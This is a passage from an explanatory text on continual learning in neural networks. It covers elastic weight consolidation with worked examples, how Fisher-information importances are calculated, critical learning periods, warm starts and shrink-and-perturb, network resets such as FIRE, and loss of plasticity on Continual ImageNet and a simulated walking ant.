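first weight = 10λ / (1 + 10λ) and second weight = 1 / (1 + 0.1λ)

| λ | First weight | Second weight | Rise in A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 0.91 |

The last two columns show the tradeoff between stability and plasticity. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes nearly all of the loss on A and increases the loss on B by 0.42. Raising it further to 100 increases the loss on B by another 0.49 but reduces the loss on A by only 0.08. No value of λ brings both losses to zero, because the two tasks have different optimal values for the first weight.

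A penalty with the same stiffness for both weights does much worse. When its strength is set to leave B's loss at 0.42, both weights move about 35 percent of the way to B's solution, and A's loss rises by 0.63, more than seven times the increase with EWC.

EWC does as well here as training on both tasks at once, but only because the penalty exactly matches the shape of A's loss. It does worse on the network from earlier sections, whose two weights, both 5, must add up to 10 for task A. Each weight has an importance of 1, and task B needs the first weight to be 9. With λ = 1, EWC moves the first weight to 7 and leaves the second at 5, so the network outputs 12 for A instead of 10, and 7 for B instead of 9. No λ leads to the weights 9 and 1, which solve both tasks, because EWC penalizes each weight's movement separately, even though a fall in one could cancel a rise in the other.

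A penalty that also covered pairs of weights would be zero all the way from (5, 5) to (9, 1). But a network with a million weights has a trillion entries in its table of pairs, so EWC keeps only the million on the diagonal, one for each weight.

### How to calculate importance

F is the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's output probabilities change when a weight changes slightly. To calculate it, a program takes an old example and, for each possible answer, finds the slope of the log of the answer's probability with respect to the weight, then squares it. It averages the squares over the answers, weighted by their probabilities, and then over the old examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this quantity because it equals the curvature of the loss near a minimum and can be calculated from slopes alone, which backpropagation already provides.

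Suppose a network has to decide between a 1 and a 7, and a weight directly sets the score for the right answer. If the network gives that answer probability p, the weight's Fisher information is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the slope for the correct answer and gives (1−p)². At p = 0.99 this is 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller than the Fisher information.

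As a result, examples that the network handles well barely count towards the importances, although later training can still make the network forget them. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, regards this as a flaw in EWC. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, also trace poor importances to vanishing slopes and propose a modified calculation.

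The choice of calculation also affects how well EWC works. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions on small photographs of ten kinds of object, which a network learned two kinds at a time. Final accuracy was 69.5 percent without EWC, 84.9 percent with the exact calculation, and 83.4 percent with what is probably the most common version. Using the exact calculation on only 500 examples gave 84.6 percent and took hardly any longer than the common version. On a simpler digit benchmark, all the versions did about equally well at their best, but the common one needed a λ that was orders of magnitude larger. Copying λ from a paper that used a different calculation can therefore make EWC look useless.

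### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. Each task applied a different random shuffle to all its pictures, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With plain gradient descent, the network lost its ability to do the first task as it learned the second. With an equally strong penalty on changing each weight, it kept more of that ability but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, it did well on both.

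van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, give numbers for a similar test with ten shuffles. After the last task, the average accuracy over all ten was 78.5 percent with plain training and 94.3 percent with EWC, against 97.6 percent for a network that trained on all the tasks together. In a replication, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed the drop in forgetting and found that EWC made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

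Kirkpatrick's team also compared the weights' importance across pairs of tasks to check whether EWC gives each task its own part of the network, as PackNet does. When the shuffle covered only a small square in the middle of the picture, both tasks relied on much the same weights. When it covered nearly the whole picture, they relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, where both tasks had the same ten possible answers.

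The harder test used Atari games. Each agent had ten games, drawn at random from 19 that this type of agent could learn to play at human level when trained on one game alone. The games came up in random order, and each could come up several times. A score of 0 on a game meant random play and 1 meant human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Agents trained with plain gradient descent stayed below a total of 1. Agents trained with EWC, at λ = 400, learned to play several games but scored less in total than ten separate networks would have.

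Besides the penalty, the agent also benefited from a separate replay buffer for each game, a few game-specific weights in each layer, and a program that worked out which game it was playing. Telling the agent the name of the game improved its score only modestly, so the recognition program worked. The experiment therefore tested EWC as part of a larger system, in which the agent also returned to old games for more practice.

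To test EWC's estimates of how much each weight matters, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent that had learned a single game. The noise did less harm when it was concentrated on low-importance weights than when it was spread evenly. They also tried noise restricted to changes that, according to the Fisher information, should not have affected the output at all. It did just as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-importance weights. They conclude that EWC is overconfident that some weights don't matter, and they think this is probably its main limitation.

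### More than two tasks

When training on a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both their values after task A and their values after task B. Huszár objects that this counts task A twice, because the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for moving away from A's solution.

For example, suppose the best values of a single weight for tasks A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and each task has an importance of 1. The best compromise is the average, 1. The weight is at 0 after A and at 0.5 after B. With one spring at 0 and another at 0.5, training on C ends at 0.83. In effect, A has three times the influence of B. Huszár's correction uses a single spring, fixed at the latest value, whose stiffness is the sum of the importances so far. Here that spring has a stiffness of 2 and is fixed at 0.5, so training on C ends at exactly 1. The storage needed also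 stays constant as tasks accumulate.

The bias can be hard to see in experiments because tuning λ separately for each task can offset it. In van de Ven and Tolias's test with ten shuffles, the original method scored 94.3 percent and a version with a single quadratic penalty scored 94.4 percent.

Summing the importances makes each new task harder to learn than the last. Suppose every task adds 1 to the importance of a weight, λ is 1, and each new task pulls on the weight with a strength of 1. After n tasks, the weight moves only 1/(n+1) of the way to the value that the next task needs, so after 99 tasks it moves a hundredth of the way. This is the same as the cold store's 1/t rule. The single-spring version that van de Ven and Tolias tested can also multiply the old importances by a number γ, at most 1, before adding the new ones. With γ = 0.9, the sum levels off at 10, and the weight always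 moves at least an eleventh of the way. The learning rate is then constant again, and the oldest tasks gradually lose their protection.

*Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning*, a study of detectors for fraudulent websites, found that EWC became less effective at maintaining performance on old tasks as their number grew, and attributed this to the weights becoming saturated. Some of this decline would happen with any method. *Forgetting in Language Models* shows that even with replay, a small model that has already learned from a very large dataset may be unable to learn new information without overwriting something.

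### Three relatives

Synaptic intelligence, from 2017, uses the same kind of penalty but calculates the importances during training instead of afterwards, so it needs no extra pass through the data. Each time a weight moves, it gets credit for the fall in the loss, which is roughly the slope times the distance moved. A weight that moves from 0.50 to 0.48 against a slope of 2 gets a credit of 0.04. At the end of the task, the program divides each weight's total credit by the square of its distance from where it started. If the loss is a simple bowl, the result is half the bowl's curvature, so this measure and the Fisher information agree up to a constant factor.

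Distillation protects the network's answers while letting its weights change freely. In learning without forgetting, the network learns the new task while reproducing the old network's probabilities for the new inputs. The program usually softens those probabilities first by dividing the scores behind them by a number called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, probabilities of 98 and 2 percent become 88 and 12 percent, so the less likely answer has more influence on training. On the ten shuffles, where the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, the method scored 72.6 percent, worse than plain training.

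Gradient projection protects old tasks by removing part of a gradient descent step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method uses stored examples to decide which part to remove, but other versions store only the directions of weight change that affect the network's outputs on old inputs. In the network whose weights must add up to 10, the stored direction for task A is (1, 1), since equal increases in both weights raise the sum fastest. At the start of task B, plain gradient descent would raise the first weight and leave the second alone. Removing the part of the step that lies along (1, 1) makes the first weight rise and the second fall by the same amount, so the sum stays at 10 throughout and the weights reach 9 and 1. However, each task leaves fewer directions in which the weights can still change. With two weights, none are left after tasks A and B, so the network could not change its weights to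 learn a third task.

### Telling apart classes from different tasks

EWC does not suit every way the post office might use its network. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three scenarios by what the network must work out for itself. In task-incremental learning, the network is always told which task an input belongs to, as when every envelope has a visible postmark. In domain-incremental learning, the postmark is missing, but the possible answers are the same for both countries, so the network need not identify the country. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new answers, and the network must choose among all of them. It might learn 1s and 7s first, then 4s and 9s, and finally have to tell a 7 from a 9.

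van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran all three on the same digits. The network learned the ten digits in five pairs. In the domain-incremental version it had to say whether a digit was the first or second of its pair without knowing the pair. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, and the last two methods before the bottom row stored 100 examples of each digit.

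| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Gradient projection | 98.5 | 87.7 | 65.1 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| All pairs together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

In the last column, EWC does no better than a network that always answers with one of the two most recent digits, which would score about 20 percent. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because the network is never trained to tell apart digits from different tasks. If it learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, a penalty can preserve the first ability while the network acquires the second, but neither task requires it to tell 1 from 2. Replay includes 1s and 2s in the same round of training, so the network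 can learn the difference.

Part of EWC's failure may come from poor estimates of how much each weight matters. With Liu and Chang's modified calculation, EWC averaged 64 percent accuracy on a class-incremental test with 100 classes of photographs and no stored examples, compared with 33 percent for the original version. But the network learned a large first batch of classes at once in that test, so there were fewer pairs of classes that it never saw together.

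Even the high scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. If the task is always identified, an engineer can divide the weights into five small networks and train one on each pair. These scored 99.6 percent. On a set of photographs in ten tasks, separate networks scored 76.8 percent and EWC 76.3 percent. EWC therefore showed no gain over separate networks from sharing weights between tasks, which ought to let earlier tasks help with later ones.

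### Penalties on language models

EWC is still a standard baseline, and van de Ven notes that a large proportion of continual learning studies include it. Engineers who update working models seem to rely on it less. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of industrial language models, lists replay among the most commonly used methods in practical systems. But its main example of a weight penalty on a whole language model is an experiment.

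People who adapt a language model usually don't have its original training data (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*). Without old data, they can't calculate how important each weight is. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) substituted a large collection of exam questions from many academic subjects to find the weights that might hold the model's knowledge of those subjects. Jiang and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that such a penalty can reduce the loss of earlier abilities.

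*GAIN* (2026) shows the whole frontier on a real model, GPT-2 Large. The experiment trained the model on one subject area after another, changing only a small add-on of 737,000 weights (a technique called LoRA), and calculated the importances from 64 pieces of text after each area. The percentages are changes in the model's error, so negative numbers are improvements:

| λ | New subject area | Earlier areas |
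|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |

As in the worked example, a weaker penalty prevents most of the forgetting while the model learns the new material almost as well, here at λ = 1,000. At λ = 100,000 the model gets better at the earlier areas, but its improvement on the new one is about 40 percent smaller. GAIN's own method, which scales existing weights, beat the λ = 100,000 setting on both measures.

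Other tests in 2026 were less favourable to EWC. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), EWC reduced forgetting only by severely impairing new learning, and a method that selects training text did better on both counts. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) varied λ from 4 to 400,000. EWC did worse than the paper's method at every setting up to 40,000 but matched it at 400,000. A poor result for EWC therefore means little unless the study searched a wide range of λ.

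How well EWC does also depends on the measure. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on four tasks in turn. Forgetting was 15.5 percent with the best EWC setting and 0.6 percent with LoRA and no penalty. But the final average accuracy on the four tasks was higher with EWC, at 67.0 percent against 59.5 percent for LoRA. The runs used different random seeds, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that size suggests LoRA forgot less partly because it had learned less.

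## Networks marked by their early training

EWC deliberately makes some weights hard to change, but early training can limit a network even when all its weights are free to change. The network can still fit its new training examples, often without error, yet do worse on unseen examples than a network without the early training.

### Blurred pictures

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a childhood cataract in neural networks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For the first part of training, they blurred each photograph by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the networks on the sharp originals for another 160 passes through the data, so every network had as much training on sharp photographs as a control network that never saw a blurred one.

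If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the networks finished with up to three times the control's error. To find out when a network is most vulnerable, the researchers started a 40-pass blur at different points in training. It did the most damage when it began around pass 30, in the middle of the period of fastest improvement, and little or none when it began much later. In catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, the most recent training does the damage.

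The lasting harm also depended on the kind of deficit. Networks that began with upside-down photographs or shuffled labels soon caught up with the control. Replacing every photograph with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail. The cosmology network had similarly learned a rule about small-scale clumping that later turned out to be incomplete.

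To see what changed inside the networks, the team added up the Fisher information, EWC's measure of importance, over all the weights. The total rose quickly at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, although accuracy kept improving slightly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. In a network trained only on sharp photographs, most of the information was in the middle layers. After 100 passes through blurred photographs, most of it was in the top layers, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped even after the photographs became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, the network could still partly reorganise itself.

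The fall in Fisher information is correlated with the end of the sensitive period, but this doesn't prove that it is the cause. The sensitive period also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a decaying schedule cannot be the whole explanation. It appeared in several types of network, and the effect was stronger in deeper ones.

### Kittens and linear networks

Biologists call such a window a critical period. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that kittens with one eye covered early in life permanently lost vision in that eye. The usual explanation is that chemical changes make it harder to form new connections as the brain ages. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, but they resemble animals in several ways. Adults can adapt to glasses that turn the world upside down, as the networks adapted to flipped photographs. Animals raised in the dark suffer milder effects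 than animals raised in the light with a visual deficit, much as noise harmed the networks less than blur did. Achille and colleagues suggest that critical periods may come from the way learning systems process information, though they do not claim that networks are valid models of the brain.

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the simplest network that has a critical period. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, so no unit can get stuck at zero. Their network had two separate pathways, like two eyes, and summed their outputs.

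Suppose the output should contain some visual feature at strength 10, and each pathway contributes the product of its weights, one per layer. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error times the product of the other weights in the same pathway. If all the weights in a pathway are equal, its strength s grows at a rate proportional to

depth × s^(2 − 2/depth) × remaining error

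With one layer the exponent is 0, so both pathways grow equally fast whatever their strengths. With two layers the exponent is 1, so a pathway that is ten times stronger grows ten times as fast and stays ten times stronger. With four layers the exponent is 1.5, so it grows about 32 times as fast and its lead widens. If one eye is covered while the other eye's pathway learns the feature, the remaining error falls to zero, so the covered eye's pathway has no error left to learn from when the eye opens. If both eyes are covered, neither pathway gets ahead, which fits the finding that kittens with one eye covered were worse off than kittens with both covered.

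In Kleinman and colleagues' simulations, when one pathway was blocked for the first 15 training passes, the other did most of the learning, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. Blocking the pathway for 15 passes after the hundredth had a negligible effect. The model also reproduced the result of a 1972 experiment in which damage to part of the open eye's retina allowed the covered eye to develop vision, but only for that part. When the researchers removed one feature from the open pathway, the blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

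The two-pathway model explains why an eye loses its influence, but not why a network's overall accuracy suffers, since the two pathways together still produce the right output. To explain the loss of accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues trained deep linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a table after training them on a different table. The early training hurt when what the network had learned from the first table was enough to fit the known entries of the second but gave poor guesses for the missing ones.

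### Starting from yesterday's network

Psychologists had already seen a similar effect in people, who recognise and say words they learned early in life faster than words they learned later. In 2000 Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph reproduced this effect in a network. They trained it on one set of patterns, then added a second set while continuing to train on the first. The network performed better on the early patterns. Ellis and Lambon Ralph attributed this to a gradual loss of plasticity, which left the network less able to tell the late patterns apart.

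Engineers do much the same when they update a working model by adding new data to the old and continuing training from the existing weights, which is called a warm start. This saves a great deal of computing. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) tested whether it harms the resulting model. They trained networks on half of a dataset until they had learned it, then on all of it, and compared them with new networks trained on all of it from scratch. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out pictures. Adam is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight.

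| Pictures | Model and training method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 18-layer network, plain gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 18-layer network, Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18-layer network, Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-layer model, plain gradient descent | 40.5 | 39.6 |

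The 18-layer networks reached the same accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images from either start, so the harm appeared only on new images. The single-layer model was hardly harmed, because its loss landscape has a single low point and training moves toward it from any start.

Stopping the first stage early did not help, since a few passes through half the data were enough to cause damage. When the pictures arrived in groups of 1,000, with training after each group, the gap grew as they accumulated. Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, which defeats the purpose of a warm start. Their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights, so they seem to have matched the fresh networks by forgetting their first training.

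### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, the program changes every weight:

new weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

With λ = 1 and no noise this is an ordinary warm start. With λ = 0 it is a fresh one.

Shrinking the weights makes a network less confident but leaves its answers the same. In a simple three-layer network, λ = 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. Suppose the scores for a digit are 5 for "7" and 0 for "1", which correspond to probabilities of 99.3 and 0.7 percent. After shrinking, the scores are 1.08 and 0, and the probabilities are 75 and 25 percent. The network still answers 7, but the error signal, which is one minus the probability of the right answer, has grown from 0.007 to 0.25.

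A warm-started network has already fitted the old examples, so they produce almost no gradient, while the new examples produce a large one and dominate training at first. Shrinking the weights restores the old examples' influence. Adding noise alone could do this too, but it would also damage what the network has learned.

In the experiment with batches of 1,000 pictures, shrink and perturb with λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as a fresh start after every batch and trained much faster. Some smaller values of λ did better than a fresh start. The method also helped when the second dataset was of a different kind from the first. An ordinary warm start then usually helped if the second dataset was small and hurt if it was large, but the size at which it began to hurt was hard to predict. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of a warm start and a fresh start.

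Later results were less consistent. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that shrink and perturb worked well in a large image network but brought only marginal gains in smaller ones.

### Why warm starts hurt, and whether they always do

Ash and Adams attribute the gap to the imbalance between old and new examples. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, suggest that it comes from reduced noise in the gradients. This noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss landscape until they settle in a wide one, which usually gives better results on new data. A pre-trained network is already insensitive to irrelevant details, such as the background of a photograph, so its gradients contain less noise and it may settle in a narrow valley. They found that a learning rate ten times higher in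 the second stage closed much of the gap, which supports this explanation.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* attributes the harm to steps that are too small for the size of the weights. Many networks rescale the signals between layers, so doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged. It also halves the slopes, and a step of a given length changes weights of twice the size by half as large a proportion. With plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is therefore

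learning rate / (size of the weights)²

If the weights double in size during the first stage, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter, even if the learning rate itself stays constant, as it did in one of the blurring experiments. The paper's experiment held the weights at their original size and raised the learning rate again for the second stage. The networks then reached the same accuracy whether the first stage had used 10, 50 or 100 percent of the data. Raising the rate worked less well without controlling the size of the weights.

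This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the treatment removed the gap. But a higher effective rate also makes training noisier, so the result fits Berariu's account as well. Weight size can't be the full explanation either. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) measured weight size, the share of active units and the variety of the networks' internal signals, and found that none consistently tracked test accuracy.

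Lee and colleagues also found that warm starts did more harm when the first dataset was smaller or had more wrong labels. This suggests that the network memorises the peculiarities of its early data and carries them forward. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* also mentions this as a common explanation. That paper argues that most experiments exaggerate the problem by changing the data abruptly, and reports that loss of plasticity matters less when the change is gradual. Berariu and colleagues still found a gap when they moved smoothly from half the data to all of it.

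*Revisiting Warm-Start Training* reports that warm starts do no harm under standard training, which includes data augmentation (training on altered copies of each picture, such as shifted or mirrored ones). Ash and Adams had not used augmentation. In Lee and colleagues' hardest test, where the first stage used a tenth of the data and half the labels were wrong, augmentation helped a great deal but did not quite close the gap. Both results could be right if warm starts are harmless after ordinary training on clean data but harmful after long training on a small amount of mislabeled data.

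### An agent's first hundred moves

Agents that learn by trial and reward start with few experiences and poor estimates of what their actions are worth, and they can overfit this early data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this tendency the primacy bias, after the finding that people often generalise from the first facts they learn and pay less attention to later ones. In one experiment, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and trained its network on them 100,000 times before going back to normal training. After almost a million further steps, the robot had still not recovered.

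To check whether a bad agent simply collects bad data, the team took an agent that had failed because it trained nine times on every step, and gave its stored experiences to a new network with random weights. The new network learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and the old network was unable to learn from them.

A replay buffer can make the bias worse. If an agent keeps all its experiences and samples them at random, the chance of choosing any one at step t is proportional to 1/t. Over a run of T steps, the expected number of times the agent samples the experience from step i is roughly proportional to ln(T/i). In a run of a million steps, the network therefore trains on the experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as on the one from step 500,000.

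As a remedy, the researchers gave the last layers of the network new random weights at regular intervals and kept the buffer. For agents that worked from measurements of the robot's body, they reset the whole network. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results. On the Atari games, 1 means human level, and on the robot tasks the maximum is 1,000.

| Agent | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
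|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last 1 of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, robots, from body measurements | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robots, from camera images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

Resets raised scores by 26 to 34 percent, with each agent at its best settings. They helped most when the agent trained many times on each step, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. They caused brief dips in performance and no lasting gain on tasks where the primacy bias was not a problem.

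### What a reset costs

These agents lose little from a reset because they keep the buffer. The new layers can learn from everything the agent has done, and performance usually returned within a few thousand steps. When the researchers emptied the buffer as well, performance suffered badly. Researchers also usually judge these agents by how many moves they need, so relearning from stored moves doesn't count against them. The brief dips in performance would be harder to accept in a robot at work.

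Resetting has greater drawbacks in other settings. The post office that threw away its American envelopes could not retrain a reset network on them. Lee and colleagues liken resetting a large model to a milder form of retraining, in which restoring the old performance takes considerable effort. Resetting only the last layers often isn't enough. In the agents, those layers can hold nearly 90 percent of the weights, but among the four image networks that Lee and colleagues tested, resetting the last layers beat the alternatives only in the network where they held a relatively large share, 18 percent. Berariu and colleagues had to reset most of an 18-layer network to close the warm-start gap, and keeping the remaining few layers did not speed up training.

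In Lee and colleagues' own solution, Hare and Tortoise, the hare is a network that trains normally. The tortoise is a running average of the hare's weights, updated like the cold store's estimate with a small α. From time to time the program resets the hare's weights to the tortoise's instead of to random values. This discards the hare's most recent and perhaps accidental changes and keeps those that have lasted. Hare and Tortoise performed about as well as methods that reinitialise the weights, without the sudden drops.

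### FIRE: the nearest fresh start

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, treat the choice of a reset as a problem with an exact solution. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, which stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Good starting weights stretch all directions about equally, so that signals pass through every layer without dying out or exploding. Han and colleagues proved that even stretching also limits how sharply the loss landscape can curve and helps keep units active. They measure unevenness as

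unevenness = sum of the squared entries of (WᵀW − I)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result is zero when W leaves all lengths unchanged. Many matrices meet this condition, and FIRE looks for the one with the smallest sum of squared changes from the old weights. The solution is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), which removes the stretching and keeps the rotation.

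Suppose W multiplies one direction by 3 and the other by 0.1. FIRE's solution multiplies both by 1, and its squared distance from the old weights is 2² + 0.9² = 4.81. A matrix that rotated everything by 90 degrees would also scale both directions equally, but its squared distance would be 11.01, and later layers would receive their signals in the wrong positions.

Calculating the solution exactly is slow for large matrices, so FIRE scales W down to a total size of 1 and then repeats a simple step, usually five times:

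new stretch = 1.5 × stretch − 0.5 × stretch³

In the example, the strong direction stays at 0.999 while the weak one rises from 0.033 to 0.25. Five rounds reduce the ratio between them from 30:1 to 4:1, which leaves some unevenness. Han and colleagues found that five rounds gave most of the benefit and that the procedure added less than 1 percent to training time.

They tested FIRE on image networks first trained on a tenth of the data. It beat every alternative on two of the three datasets. On the third, with a transformer (the type of network behind language models), it lost only to a method that uses the data to decide how much to shrink the weights. When data arrived in ten stages, a full reset caused a sharp drop in accuracy each time, while FIRE caused little or none. FIRE also beat shrink and perturb on all three Atari games tested, but clearly beat a full reset on only one.

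The team also continued training a small language model, with about 100 million weights, on a broader mixture of text. Here a full reset did worse than leaving the model alone, because the loss of old knowledge outweighed any gain in plasticity. FIRE beat both, and it also beat shrink and perturb, although the researchers had tuned shrink and perturb and not FIRE. (Whether much larger language models lose plasticity during pre-training is a separate question.)

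FIRE's measure of stability is cruder than EWC's because it counts a change to an unimportant weight as heavily as a change to a vital one. It therefore can't guarantee that the network keeps any particular ability. That did little harm in these tests, because the network still had its old data and could repair the damage. Han and colleagues did not test FIRE without old data. In their image tests, methods that replace single units during training did poorly, but those methods are meant for a different failure, in which a network can no longer fit even its training data.

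## Networks that lose the ability to learn: Continual ImageNet and the walking ant

Warm-started networks could still fit their training pictures, but after many changes of task a network can lose that ability too. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed how severe this loss can be, using photographs and a simulated walking robot. The experiments ran much longer than usual because the damage often appears only after many tasks.

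### Two thousand pairs of photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled with nouns. Dohare and colleagues used 1,000 of its classes to build Continual ImageNet, a sequence of small tasks. In each task the network learns to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, and then moves on to another pair, perhaps stop signs and school buses. The 1,000 classes can form about half a million pairs.

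Each task has 1,200 training photographs, 600 of each class, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The network goes through them 250 times in batches of 100, for a total of 3,000 updates, and then classifies 200 photographs it has not seen. Its six layers receive random weights only once, before the first task, and it starts each later task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one.

The pairs come in random order, so later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones. Nobody tests the network on earlier pairs, so forgetting cannot lower its score directly. If the score on new pairs falls, the network has become worse at learning.

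The network classified up to 88 percent of the test photographs correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task its accuracy had fallen to near or below that of a linear network, which has a single layer and can only add up weighted pixel values. In an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) reported a drop from 89 to 77 percent, so the share of mistakes roughly doubled. Changing the learning rate did not prevent the decline. The highest rate shown gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks but ended up below the linear network. At lower rates, accuracy improved for a while, then declined until it was only slightly better than the linear network's.

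The output layer may have contributed to the loss of plasticity. In an earlier experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues, a network received new output units for each task, and most of the apparent loss disappeared when the researchers removed the old ones. Dohare's team therefore set the weights of the two output units to zero at every change of task. They acknowledge that this signals the change to the learning system. It also resets the linear network completely, since that network has no other weights. After 2,000 tasks, the deep network was doing no better than a one-layer network that kept nothing from earlier tasks.

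The team repeated the test on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, without resetting the output weights or telling the network when the shuffle changed. The network saw 60,000 digits once each under each shuffle, for up to 800 shuffles. Its accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. The fall was worst in small networks, but even a network with 10,000 units per layer lost some accuracy. Accuracy fell whether the shuffle changed every 10,000 digits or every million.

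The objection that *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* raises to abrupt changes also applies to these tests, and an experiment from Google DeepMind supports it. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise random labels for photographs, then repeatedly replaced some of the labels. Replacing 1 percent at a time did little harm, but replacing 10 percent at a time led to a rapid decline, even though the total number of replacements was the same. The size of the drop on Continual ImageNet therefore measures the effect of abrupt changes.

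### Adding classes five at a time

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five of the classes in CIFAR-100. After every 200 passes through the training set, they added five more classes, until the network had all 100. The old photographs stayed in the training set, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. Because more classes are harder to tell apart, they compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes.

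Up to 40 classes, the network already trained on earlier classes was more accurate than one trained from scratch, because what it had learned helped with the new classes. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

This is in effect a warm start repeated 19 times. The training included altered copies of each picture and raised the learning rate again at every stage. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* found that a warm start does no harm under this kind of standard training. The two results agree for the first seven additions of classes, and the harm accumulated only with further additions.

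### An ant on a changing floor

The team's third test used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, with eight joints. It learned with PPO, the algorithm from the CoinRun experiments. The ant earns reward mainly for moving forwards, and loses some for large movements and hard contacts. An attempt lasts at most 1,000 time steps and ends early if the ant jumps too high. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction of the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2, and the ant had to learn a new way of walking.

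With standard PPO, the ant walked well until the friction first changed, then kept getting worse. The better versions described below also did badly just after each change, but then recovered. The distribution shift itself causes the immediate drop, so the sign of lost plasticity is standard PPO's failure to recover.

The researchers then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every attempt. Experiments with these robots usually stop at about 3 million steps, which helps explain why the collapse had attracted so little attention. Dohare and colleagues think the agent forgot a good way of walking and then could not learn one again.

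### Why the data change when the floor does not

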